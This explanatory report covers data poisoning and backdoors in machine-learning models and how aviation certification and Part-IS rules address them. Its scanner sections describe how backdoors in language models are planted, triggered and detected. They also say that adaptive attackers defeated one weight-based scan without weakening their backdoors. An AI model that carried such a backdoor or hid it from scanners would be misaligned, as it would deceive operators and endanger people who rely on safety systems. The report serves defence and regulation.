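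Training doesn't have to take much more computing than usual, because each model processes only a thousandth of the data. Using the models takes far more computing than usual, because every input has to go through all 1,000. If each model took 4.6 milliseconds, as the traffic-sign network did in the STRIP experiments, running them one after another would take 4.6 seconds. An aircraft would have to run many of them in parallel to guide a landing.

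*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several models. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate model needs at least n clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of size N can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were needed, the limit would be around ten poisoned images. If the conjecture holds, partition voting would be close to the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

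If the 20,000 maintenance records in the earlier example were split among 1,000 models, each would get 20 records, which is probably too few to train a useful model. If the firm had many suppliers with similar records, it could instead train a separate model on each supplier's records. One dishonest supplier could then change only one vote, no matter how many records it submitted. The models must not all start from the same downloaded network, though, because a backdoor in that network could change every vote.

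### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. The attacker in their proofs is a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer.

One way to plant a backdoor works on any model and uses a digital signature. The company supplying the model adds a hidden check that changes the answer when the input contains a valid signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce one, so a customer who can only send inputs and read the answers has no realistic chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. A customer who can inspect the model's parameters might still notice the check.

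Another construction prevents even that, but only for certain algorithms that choose features at random and then learn how to combine them. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. The customer cannot detect the backdoor even with the parameters and all the training data. Clean data and a correct training program therefore do not rule out a backdoor if the trainer also chooses the random numbers.

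These results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature. They rule out efficient tests, whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger, but not an impractically long search. They also do not show that someone who can only contribute training data could plant such a backdoor. For an aviation company, they are mainly a reason to be careful about who trains its models.

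### Scanning finished models

Scanners can still find many backdoors planted by more ordinary means. From 2020, TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, held contests in which teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the teams settled on two approaches. *Weight analysis*, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters, is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. *Trigger inversion*, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, was arguably more successful.

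ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner for object detectors, classified 94% of 594 detectors correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. It took minutes per model, while some older scanners averaged 50 hours. Clean detectors made the task harder because many have natural weaknesses that a specially designed patch can exploit more than half the time.

BAIT was the most successful TrojAI scanner for language models. It searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the question. Its average *AUC* on 125 language models was 0.98. AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

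*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for the trigger itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different settings. It then collects recurring phrases and tests each one's effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one, and the model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

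It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on many of the fixed-sentence models. The table gives the share of backdoored models each scanner detected.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
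| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests, and ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers specified what the attacker wanted the model to do. But the comparison is small, with 6 to 12 models in each row, and the same researchers built both the winning scanner and the backdoored models.

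If a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors finds none in a model, the odds that the model has one fall to about an eighth of what they were, provided that the backdoor would resemble those in the test. An undated forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that scanning without knowing the attacker's aim will inevitably cause many false alarms, since ordinary models have countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". In the Microsoft results, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which suggests that a scanner can avoid at least some of them. But 13 models are too few to settle the matter, since the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

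Backdoors with less obvious triggers are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their poisoned data, using a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. BAIT missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* that depended on the input's length. The TrojAI researchers found that four scanners with perfect contest scores did much worse on 12 models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst result was close to guessing.

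Some newer methods don't need the model to produce any text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads only the parameters of a fine-tuned model. The scan identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and the adaptation didn't make the backdoors less effective.

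*LoRAScan* (2026) checks each input during use, as STRIP does, and is designed for language models fine-tuned with a small set of added parameters. In a test with several types of backdoor, it rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered inputs and accepted 96.6% of the same number of clean inputs. At that rate it would reject about one in 30 ordinary requests, which might be acceptable for an office assistant but would be a nuisance in a tool that crews rely on.

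Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that a company can only access over the internet. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images as well as text.

A backdoor is hard to remove even after it has been found. One TrojAI team reduced the attack success rate on language-processing models from 98.7% to 5.8% by using reconstructed triggers to retrain them. But the programme's final report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may have weaknesses that nobody has found. A developer of a safety-related system should therefore reject a backdoored model and train a new one on checked data.

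## Cybersecurity in aircraft certification

Filters and scanners can miss a backdoor, so a manufacturer that wants to use a machine-learning model in an aircraft also has to convince a regulator that the aircraft is secure. European and US regulators already require this for ordinary software and networks. But neither EASA's guidance on securing aircraft designs nor the rule the FAA proposed in 2024 contains anything about training data.

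Regulators have little experience of real attacks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. GAO warns that growing connections between avionics and outside networks give attackers more opportunities.

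### From EASA's 2020 decision to the industry standards

EASA used to handle cybersecurity through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for one particular design. In July 2020, Decision 2020/006/R added permanent cybersecurity provisions to the certification specifications for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. The same decision created AMC 20-42 (EASA, *AMC-20 Amendment 18*, 2020).

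The provision for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, is two paragraphs long. The applicant (the company seeking approval) must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction* (IUEI) that could make the aeroplane less safe. It must show that it has identified and assessed the security risks and reduced them where necessary, and it must provide instructions for keeping the protections working. According to the proposed US rule, the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), EASA took this wording directly from a US advisory group in which EASA staff had taken part.

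The engineering detail is in industry standards, which have two numbers because EUROCAE and RTCA each publish an equivalent version.

| Text | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1319 | Certification specification, binding once it is in a design's certification basis | The requirement to protect the aeroplane |
| AMC 20-42 | Non-binding, one accepted way to comply | Risk assessment, testing and upkeep in outline |
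| ED-202A/DO-326A | Industry standard recognised in AMC 20-42 | The security process during design and certification |
| ED-203A/DO-356A | Industry standard recognised in AMC 20-42 | Methods for carrying out that process |
| ED-204/DO-355 | Industry standard recognised in AMC 20-42 | Protection of aircraft in service |

Airworthiness rules cover only attacks that could affect an aircraft's safety. The FAA gives the example of a device that reads passengers' credit cards. A thief might want to attack it, but the rules do not cover such an attack unless it could spread to systems that affect safety.

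### The product security risk assessment

EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out the steps. They apply to new aircraft types, to changes to existing ones and to some separately approved equipment. Suppose a company wants to connect an airliner's flight management computer, which stores the route, to a satellite internet link so that the airline can send new routes during a flight. The company would work through these steps:

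1. **Scope.** The company describes the *security environment*, meaning the outside organisations and processes that the design depends on, and states its assumptions about them. It might assume that the airline controls who can log in to its route-planning server.
2. **Assets.** It lists what needs protection, such as the computer, its software and the stored route.
3. **Attack paths.** It works out how an attacker could reach those assets. One path runs from the internet through the satellite link, and another starts with an infected maintenance laptop.
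4. **Threat conditions and their severity.** A *threat condition* is the effect that an attack could have on the aircraft. If the route disappears, the crew can navigate by other means. A believable but wrong route near mountains could be catastrophic.
5. **Level of threat.** The company judges how difficult each attack would be, given the protections already in the design.
6. **Decision.** It combines severity with difficulty and decides whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk is too high, the company adds a security measure, tests it and assesses the risk again, until every remaining risk is acceptable.

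AMC 20-42 gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk. EASA explains that an attack with a "major" (mid-severity) effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, but acceptable on a large helicopter. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about the same design, and EASA makes the final decision.

The company can reduce a risk by making the attack harder, for instance with a filter that accepts only properly signed routes. It can also make a successful attack less harmful, such as with a separate system that warns the crew about high ground. The second approach is more promising against poisoning, because an independent warning system can work even if no one knows how the attacker corrupted the model.

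### Security assurance levels, tests and upkeep

The standards grade security measures by *security assurance level* (SAL), because a badly written filter, for example, may not stop an attacker. A higher level requires more rigorous development and checking. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper from the Aerospace Industries Association, the US manufacturers' trade association, compares these grades to the levels engineers already use for safety. Software must meet level A, the most demanding, if its failure could be catastrophic, but only level D if the effects would be minor. Similarly, SAL 3 applies to measures that guard against the more severe threat conditions. If an equipment supplier has already built a measure to a certain level, the aircraft manufacturer may be able to take credit for that work in its own assessment.

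The company then has to verify that its measures work. EASA expects a mix of analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests and, when necessary, tests in which engineers act as attackers. For the route filter, they might send forged and malformed routes and check that it blocks them all. Such tests reveal much less about a backdoored model, because the testers would have to guess the trigger.

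To keep the aircraft secure in service, the company gives operators instructions on matters such as managing encryption keys and monitoring the protections. Operators report security incidents to the company, which must tell the authorities if an incident could make the aircraft unsafe. When something goes wrong, the company should consider whether an attack caused it.

EASA also asks the company to assess threats it did not foresee in earlier assessments. If one creates an unacceptable risk, the company should tell operators and the authority how to reduce it. This could matter for poisoning, since researchers have repeatedly developed attacks that overcome earlier obstacles. A company that approved a model because known attacks failed against its architecture might have to reassess it when a stronger attack appears.

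### Newer editions of the standards

The industry has revised some of these standards since 2020. EUROCAE's *ED-202B* replaced ED-202A in October 2024 and better explains how to judge whether a change to an aircraft affects its security. ED-204A/DO-355A, a newer edition of the standard on protection in service, covers aircraft from daily operation to decommissioning. An organisation that subcontracts any of this work remains responsible for the aircraft's information security, according to an excerpt published by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards.

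The methods document, ED-203A, is changing more slowly. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* lists a draft change to it as due in September 2025. However, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) announces a set of answers to common industry questions that still pairs ED-202B with ED-203A. AMC 20-42 still names the 2014 edition of ED-202A. An applicant that prefers the newer edition can ask EASA to accept it as an alternative way to comply.

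### Special conditions and the proposed US rule

The FAA still relies on special conditions for cybersecurity. It started with the Boeing 787 and has since applied them to every new large airplane and every relevant design change, issuing 68 between 2013 and 2022. Unlike an AMC, a special condition binds the applicant.

A recent set, in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), concerns a plan by Honeywell to connect previously isolated systems on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks. Honeywell must do the following:

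- Protect the airplane's electronic systems from unauthorised sources outside it, including access made possible by maintenance work.
- Identify and assess security threats, and put effective protections in place.
- Give the operator procedures for keeping the airplane secure, including after later modifications.

These conditions are very general. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, notes that the FAA normally puts the technical details in a separate document, which specifies the evidence needed for both the company and the inspectors. The published conditions therefore do not include everything the FAA asks a particular applicant to show.

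According to GAO, the applicant gives the FAA a risk assessment, and FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture. The applicant must reduce any risks to the FAA's satisfaction, then test the protections on a prototype under an FAA-approved test plan. If the protections depend on the airline, the airline must run a network security programme that covers access to the aircraft's systems and incident response.

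In August 2024, the FAA proposed replacing most of these special conditions with a permanent rule, section 25.1319, along with similar rules for engines and propellers. Applicants would have to assess the risks from all IUEI and reduce them as necessary for "safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". The proposal does not cover small airplanes or helicopters because the FAA considers its existing rules for them sufficient. EASA, by contrast, added provisions for these aircraft. An accompanying draft advisory circular refers applicants to the industry guidance they already use.

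The proposed change is mostly administrative. The FAA says it would apply the same substantive requirements as before, and estimates that issuing fewer special conditions would save the agency about $92,000 a year. US manufacturers would also benefit from closely matching US and European rules. But the wording of the proposal would give developers no new protection against data poisoning.

The final rule is late, and there is no sign that the FAA has issued it. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association expected the rule that year. By December 2025, its *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) gave the second half of 2026 as the expected date. GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July 2026. On 4 December 2026, the rule was not on the federal list of rules under White House review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. That absence proves little, since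 the FAA classed the rule as not significant and such rules do not normally need this review.

The Aerospace Industries Association found that the FAA's draft AI roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity, although the FAA wanted to start with low-risk uses and have designers plan for AI system failures. This criticism applies to the draft, not to the roadmap the FAA published later in 2024.

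### Does IUEI include poisoned training data?

Whether aviation cybersecurity rules cover data poisoning depends partly on the definition of intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), which the FAA takes from an RTCA glossary. IUEI is any event or circumstance, caused by a person, that could affect the aircraft. The person's action must result from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or the aircraft's system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming.

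Suppose an intruder breaks into a data supplier's server and changes the labels on thousands of runway images. A year later, a manufacturer trains a landing-camera model on those images, and the first aircraft using the model flies three years after that.

On a broad reading, this is IUEI, because the intruder modified information without permission and the modification could affect the aircraft. The definition sets no time limit and does not require the information to be on board. It also includes malware, which an attacker can plant in a program long before anyone installs it. The FAA lists software that mechanics load onto aircraft as a possible source of vulnerabilities, and a poisoned model would normally arrive this way.

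A narrower reading is based on the word "interaction" and on the purpose of the rules, which is to protect the aircraft's own equipment, systems and networks. The FAA generally expects an applicant to show that the design keeps out unauthorised users and prevents malicious changes to systems needed for safe operation. The intruder in this example never connects to an aircraft or changes anything installed on one, and the mechanics load exactly the file that the manufacturer approved.

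The broad reading is more convincing for this intruder, because the definition lists information separately from the aircraft's interfaces. It would be odd to count malware planted on a supplier's server but not false labels planted there. EASA seems to agree, since its non-binding concept paper extends the AMC 20-42 assessment to machine learning.

Even the broad reading leaves out some attackers, because the action has to be unauthorised. A contractor who deliberately mislabels images has permission to edit them, although a regulator could reasonably answer that permission to label images does not include permission to falsify the labels. That answer does not work for someone who buys a lapsed web domain and changes the pictures on it, as in the attack that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year, because the buyer owns the domain and has no agreement with the developer. Someone who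 posts misleading text on their own website is in a similar position.

An attacker might activate a backdoor by placing a painted board beside a runway, where the landing camera will see it. This involves no electronic access, so a regulator might treat it as a physical attack. The earlier change to the training data could still count as IUEI, but an assessor who considered only attacks on the aircraft in service might miss both the data change and the board.

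Even with a clearer definition, the assessor would still have to judge how difficult the attack is. For an attack through a satellite link, engineers can examine each barrier and try to get past it. But the difficulty of poisoning depends on factors such as the model's architecture, the training method and the choice of target, and success rates in the image experiments ranged from almost zero to nearly 100%. An applicant could in good faith pick a low figure and conclude that the risk was acceptable. Until regulators set a method for judging the difficulty, it would be safer to assume that the attack succeeds and design the rest of the aircraft to tolerate it.

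### Software flaws and learned flaws

The existing process works best for flaws in code. Suppose the program that receives new routes does not check message length, so an overlong message can overwrite part of the computer's memory. An engineer can find the mistake by reading the code or by sending the program many malformed messages. The engineer then corrects a few lines, confirms that the program now rejects the overlong message, and checks which other functions the change could affect. After approval, mechanics load the corrected version onto every aircraft.

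When a model has learned to misread stop signs with a yellow sticker, the flaw lies in the combined effect of many parameters, not in a line of code. The programs that trained it and run it may both be free of errors. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly warns against assuming that a nearly defect-free implementation of a model is good enough.

A poisoned model is also harder to repair than faulty aircraft code. Retraining on cleaned data can change every parameter, so the developer must repeat the tests done on the old model. If nobody knows the trigger, the developer cannot directly confirm that the backdoor is gone. Correcting aircraft code is slow too, because the company must show that the change is safe, but engineers can usually limit their checks to the parts that the change affects.

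Investigators would have a similar problem after an incident. A hacker who breaks in through a satellite link may leave traces in the aircraft's network records, but a poisoned model leaves none there because the break-in happened years earlier at another company. To investigate properly, the manufacturer would need to have kept the training data and records of their provenance for as long as the aircraft was flying, which may be several decades. Under AMC 20-42, the manufacturer is expected to consider an attack as a possible cause, but not specifically to keep the data and these records.

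A skilled programmer can hide a malicious function in code, and reviewers may overlook it for years. Developers can find some backdoors in trained models with the scanners described earlier. But a reviewer can work out what a suspicious function does by reading it, whereas working out what suspicious parameters do usually requires experimenting with the model.

### The industry's own warning

Some companies subject to these rules have concluded that the rules are inadequate for machine learning. The association's February 2024 paper came from its Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Subcommittee. The working group consisted of Anup Raje of Honeywell, Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman and Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace, who chaired the subcommittee. Sean Sullivan of Boeing was the subcommittee's vice chair.

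They argue that the safety of a model depends on its training data and the computers and tools used to build it, as well as the finished software. Existing standards may help secure that software on an aircraft but are "insufficient for complete protection". They write that current guidance "does not provide any protection against data poisoning or bias introduction". They found an even larger gap for ground systems, where the standard used to develop air traffic control software had no cybersecurity counterpart.

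The paper called on two committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, to add security to the first edition of ED-324/ARP6983, the machine-learning standard they were writing together. It called for protecting the models and the environment in which developers train them, with stricter measures for more dangerous uses. It also called for *learning assurance*, the planned and recorded steps that give confidence in a model's data and training, to include protecting the data from attackers.

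These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. They make aircraft, engines and avionics, and the paper warns that without security guidance it may be impossible to show that an AI product complies with the rules, which would delay its approval. They therefore want a clear standard they know how to meet, and companies like them help write such standards. This is a reason to be wary of their views on how strict the standard should be, but less of a reason to doubt that a gap exists, since they were admitting that their industry had no agreed way to secure products it hoped to sell.

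Current guidance offers some protection, so the paper's claim that it offers none is somewhat exaggerated. AMC 20-42 already leads applicants to limit the harm from a successful attack, and an independent warning system can catch a dangerous mistake whether a hacker or a poisoned dataset caused it. The paper also covers the existing standards in a few sentences, without going through their individual requirements. But it is right about the more specific problem, because AMC 20-42 has no guidance on how to check a dataset, vet its suppliers or test a model for backdoors.

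By December 2025, the committees had responded by setting up a joint subgroup on cybersecurity, SG9. In its annual report that month, the association's subcommittee wrote that aviation's discussions of AI were covering safety but that "cybersecurity needs more attention".

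## Part-IS, the European information security rules for aviation organisations

Certification deals with the aircraft, but data poisoning happens earlier, at the companies that collect and label data and train models. Since October 2025, European law has required aviation companies to manage information security risks that could affect safety. These rules, known as Part-IS, consist of two regulations that impose almost the same duties. The regulations are binding, but EASA's AMC and guidance on how to comply with them are not.

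### Who has to comply

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) has applied since 16 October 2025 to airport operators, companies that manage traffic on airport aprons, and companies that design or produce aircraft and parts. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance companies, flight schools, simulator operators, air navigation service providers and several smaller groups. Aviation authorities, including EASA, must also follow it for their own systems. According to EASA's FAQ *Information Security (Part-IS)*, the Commission meant to issue the two regulations together, but publication problems delayed the second.

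Companies that work only on certain light aircraft are exempt from Part-IS. Others can apply for an exemption if they show that their work poses no information security risk to aviation safety, as a maker of cabin carpets might. A non-European airline does not have to comply, but any of its maintenance or training branches with an EASA certificate must.

Companies that label images, publish datasets or sell pretrained models are on neither list. Part-IS applies to them only if they hold one of the listed aviation approvals.

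### ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for an *information security management system* (ISMS), a documented process for finding, treating and monitoring information security risks. EASA considers most of Part-IS consistent with the standard, so a certified company can extend its ISMS instead of building a second one.

The certificate is not enough by itself, because the standard lets a company choose which activities to include and how much risk to accept. A maintenance company could hold a certificate that covers its customer records but not its archive of inspection images. Under Part-IS, the system must include everything that could affect aviation safety, and aviation rules determine how much risk is acceptable.

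NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which covers important organisations in many sectors. In both Part-IS regulations, the European Commission accepts compliance with NIS2 security requirements that are equivalent to those of Part-IS, but the aviation authority has to check that a company's measures have the same effect. Complying with Part-IS does not satisfy NIS2, because the Commission does not treat Part-IS as a sector-specific law that replaces the directive. EASA has been working with the Commission to let companies count compliance with one towards the other, but for now a large airline may have to satisfy both.

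### Machine learning in the regulations and guidance

Neither regulation mentions machine learning or training data in its scope, its definitions or its list of what an ISMS must do. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex II (Part-IS.I.OR)* (2023), the 77-page guidance to the second regulation, mentions machine learning once, in a note that gives it as an example of the significant technological changes that should lead a company to review its security policy. The guidance also discusses attacks on "training systems", meaning flight simulators and other equipment for training people.

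EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) updates the guidance for manufacturers and airports. Its revised passages on exemptions, proportionality, risk treatment and staff competence add nothing about machine learning. EASA connects Part-IS to machine learning in provision ORG-02 of its machine-learning concept paper.

The general wording of Part-IS is still broad enough to cover training data. Both regulations deal with risks to "data used for civil aviation purposes", which on an ordinary reading includes images used to train an inspection model. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, procedure or security measure, so downloading images without checking their hashes could be one. Their definition of a threat does not require unauthorised access. EASA explains that the regulations use "information security" instead of "cybersecurity" to include non-digital threats.

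Part-IS therefore seems to cover the contractor who mislabels images and the buyer of a lapsed web domain, two attackers who are hard to fit into the definition of IUEI.

### Risk assessment for an X-ray inspection model

Suppose a maintenance company wants a model that finds cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts. It has 20,000 images from its own inspections, pays an outside contractor to mark the cracks, and fine-tunes an image-recognition network downloaded from the internet. The regulation sets out the company's duties, and EASA's guidance supplies the detail. Neither text deals with training data, so how they apply to this model has to be inferred.

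The company must first set up an information security management system (ISMS) (point 200). According to EASA, it must cover every role, process and information system that could contribute to a safety problem. That would include the image archive, the labelling software and the computers used for training, since a missed crack could cause a part to fail in flight.

Point 205 requires the company to assess each risk to aviation safety by judging how likely an attack is and how severe its consequences would be. EASA gives an example grid for combining the two, but companies may use their own.

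| Worst effect on safety | Attack potential low | Attack potential medium | Attack potential high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Accept | Accept | Accept with conditions |
| Incident | Accept | Accept with conditions | Reject |
| Accident | Accept with conditions | Reject | Reject |

EASA rates an attack's potential as low if the attack is possible in theory but not known to have happened, and as medium if it is possible and something similar may have happened. A missed crack belongs in the last row. No one is known to have poisoned an aircraft inspection model, which suggests a low rating and a conditionally acceptable risk. But attackers have poisoned spam filters and a malware checker, so an assessor who counts attacks outside aviation could rate the potential as medium, which would make the risk unacceptable.

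"Medium" is the better choice. EASA also suggests considering the resources and expertise an attacker would need, and Carlini and colleagues showed that some poisoning attacks cost very little. A company that accepts a low-potential, high-severity risk should also be able to detect an attack early, but it could rarely guarantee early detection of a backdoor.

The company must repeat the assessment when something relevant changes. EASA's examples include a new supplier, a newly discovered threat and lessons from an incident. Switching to another pretrained network would qualify, as would the publication of a stronger poisoning attack.

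An airline that flies aircraft with a certified model on board has less to do, because EASA allows it to treat a certified product as already covered if the certificate is valid and the airline follows the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer is then responsible for the training data and must assess the risks in its own organisation under Regulation 2022/1645.

### Suppliers outside aviation

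Under point 205(b), the company must identify where its dealings with other organisations could expose either side to information security risks. EASA suggests mapping the flow of data and recording whether each party produces, processes, passes on or uses them. This is easy for the X-ray images, which the company's inspectors produce, the contractor processes and the company uses for training. The map would be incomplete for the downloaded network, because the company probably does not know who took or labelled the pictures the network learned from.

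If a supplier is subject to Part-IS, each company manages its own risks and can share information with the other. A labelling contractor is usually not subject to it, so the maintenance company is accountable for the risks the contractor creates. EASA lets the maintenance company either put controls in place within its own organisation or require the contractor to do so in the contract.

EASA recommends that any service contract require the supplier to report relevant security incidents within an agreed time and to name a contact person. A contract for image labelling could sensibly add a record of who labelled each image, digital signatures on finished batches, and a right to audit the work. It could also require the contractor to warn the company about bad data discovered after the job is finished.

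Contract terms work only if the supplier agrees to them, and the publisher of a free network normally signs nothing. A contractor can also meet every term and still employ someone who secretly mislabels images. The company's own controls are therefore more important. Its inspectors could relabel a random sample without seeing the contractor's answers, which would catch wrong labels but not clean-label poison. The company could also scan the downloaded network for backdoors or choose one whose publisher documents the training data.

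A small workshop may find all this excessive. Point 200(d) says that a company's processes must correspond to the nature and complexity of its activities, based on its security risks. The 2025 guidance from EASA adds three factors for manufacturers and airports:

- the organisation's place in the chain of activities that affect safety, and how safety-relevant its partners are
- the complexity of its structure, such as the number of staff, departments and sites
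- the complexity of its computer systems and data, and their connections to outside parties

By the same reasoning, a maintenance company could do very little checking of a model that sorts invoices, but even a small company would have to check a model that decides whether a cracked part goes back on an aircraft. If a qualified inspector also read every X-ray before seeing the model's answer, a poisoned model could do less harm and the company could justify lighter checks on its suppliers.

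### Risk treatment

Point 210 requires the company to treat every unacceptable risk. EASA expects a plan that sets priorities and deadlines and names the people responsible. Senior management has to accept any delay. Insurance does not count as treatment because it does not make an accident less likely.

For the X-ray model, the plan could include hash checks on the image archive, independent relabelling and a backdoor scan. A second model trained on the same images would be a poor safeguard, since the same poison could affect both. In its advice on reporting, EASA says more generally that a deliberate attack can defeat assumptions about independence that hold for random failures.

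The company should also check whether a measure creates new unacceptable risks. Adding clean images to dilute suspected poison could create such risks, as it did in experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

### Detection and response

Point 215 requires the company to have an internal system for reporting security problems. EASA wants the system to accept reports from suppliers, customers and outside researchers as well as staff. A labeller who noticed that someone had changed finished labels would then know where to report it.

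Point 220 requires measures to detect, respond to and recover from incidents. The detection strategy should cover all known threats that could have unacceptable safety consequences, and EASA suggests looking for departures from a system's normal behaviour. Such monitoring would help with general degradation but not much with a backdoor. The company would guard against backdoors better by monitoring the data and, for instance, investigating any label that changes after approval.

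EASA comes closest to describing poisoning when it gives a compromised development environment as an example of an incident with a delayed effect on safety. The delay makes the response harder. If the company discovered altered labels after the model had been in use for six months, it would have to replace the model and also find and reinspect the parts that the model had cleared, some of which would already be flying. To do this, it would need to know which data went into each version of the model and which version examined each part.

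Recovery would be simpler because the company could return to human inspection while it retrained the model. This would slow the work without making it less safe. EASA describes a similar case in which an operator stops loading aircraft software after discovering an attack on the loading process.

### Reporting within 72 hours

A company must report to its authority any incident or vulnerability that poses a significant risk to aviation safety (point 230). EASA interprets a significant risk as a condition that could result in an accident or serious incident. The company must report within 72 hours of learning of the problem, but the authority expects to hear at once if the danger is immediate and particularly significant. The company must send a follow-up report once it knows how it will recover and prevent a repetition.

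The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that the company has not yet adequately addressed. If the company found a backdoor in an X-ray model in use, it would probably have to report the backdoor even if nobody had ever triggered it.

However, the deadline does not help if nobody notices the poisoning. A model might miss a crack because someone altered its training labels, and the company might report an ordinary inspection error. EASA recognises that the person who reports an occurrence may be unable to tell whether an attack caused it. If later analysis shows that one did, the company should update its report. For the X-ray model, that analysis would be possible only if the company had kept the training images and labels.

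Contract terms and the internal reporting system make it more likely that someone will notice poisoning. A contractor that discovers a break-in on its server would have to tell the company, which could then examine the affected images. These measures are much less effective against poisoning that involves no break-in, such as when the new owner of a web domain changes a picture.

The reporting duty is more useful after the first discovery, because authorities must have procedures for sharing relevant information with each other and with the companies they oversee. If one company reported a backdoor in a popular pretrained network, authorities could alert others to check their own models. Those companies could check only if they had recorded which network they started from.

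### Contracted work, staff and records

Point 235 has stricter rules for contractors, but EASA explains that they apply only to contractors who help manage information security. The company must oversee these contractors and make sure the authority can have access to them. EASA also expects the company to assess them in advance and have a contractual right to audit them.

Point 235 would probably cover a firm hired to scan the X-ray model for backdoors, because EASA lists vulnerability scanning among its examples. It would not cover the firm that labels the images, although that firm has a much better opportunity to poison the model. The company can still write audit rights and access for the authority into the labelling contract, but point 235 does not require it to.

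Point 240 requires the company to establish the identity and trustworthiness of people with access to systems and data covered by Part-IS. EASA's suggestions include checking employment history and criminal records, with stricter criteria for administrators who have unsupervised access to the most safety-relevant data. Anyone on the company's own staff who could change the X-ray labels would need a check. The company would be wise to require one for the contractor's labellers in the contract. Background checks may deter or exclude some dishonest insiders, but they don't prevent an honest employee from downloading poisoned images.

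Staff must also be competent to do the work. EASA warns that the usual lists of cybersecurity skills focus on standard information technology and may need adapting. A company that trains its own models would need someone who understands how poisoning works, although EASA's guidance does not mention this skill.

The record-keeping rules in point 245 cover evidence of how the company manages security, such as risk assessments, contracts and records of security events. EASA recommends protecting these records from unauthorised changes and suggests using digital signatures. But a training dataset is not itself a security record, so the company could meet point 245 and still delete the images and labels when training ends. Its risk treatment plan should include keeping them so that it can investigate poisoning later.

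### Oversight and the first year

National aviation authorities oversee most companies. EASA oversees others directly, including aircraft designers it has approved and maintenance companies outside the EU. An authority can record a failure to comply as a *finding*, which the company then has to correct (point 225). Companies also need approval for changes to their ISMS, unless a procedure the authority has already approved covers them (point 255). EASA gives changes in outsourced work as an example of what may need the authority's attention. The authority could therefore review a company's plan to move the labelling of safety-relevant images to an outside contractor before the work begins.

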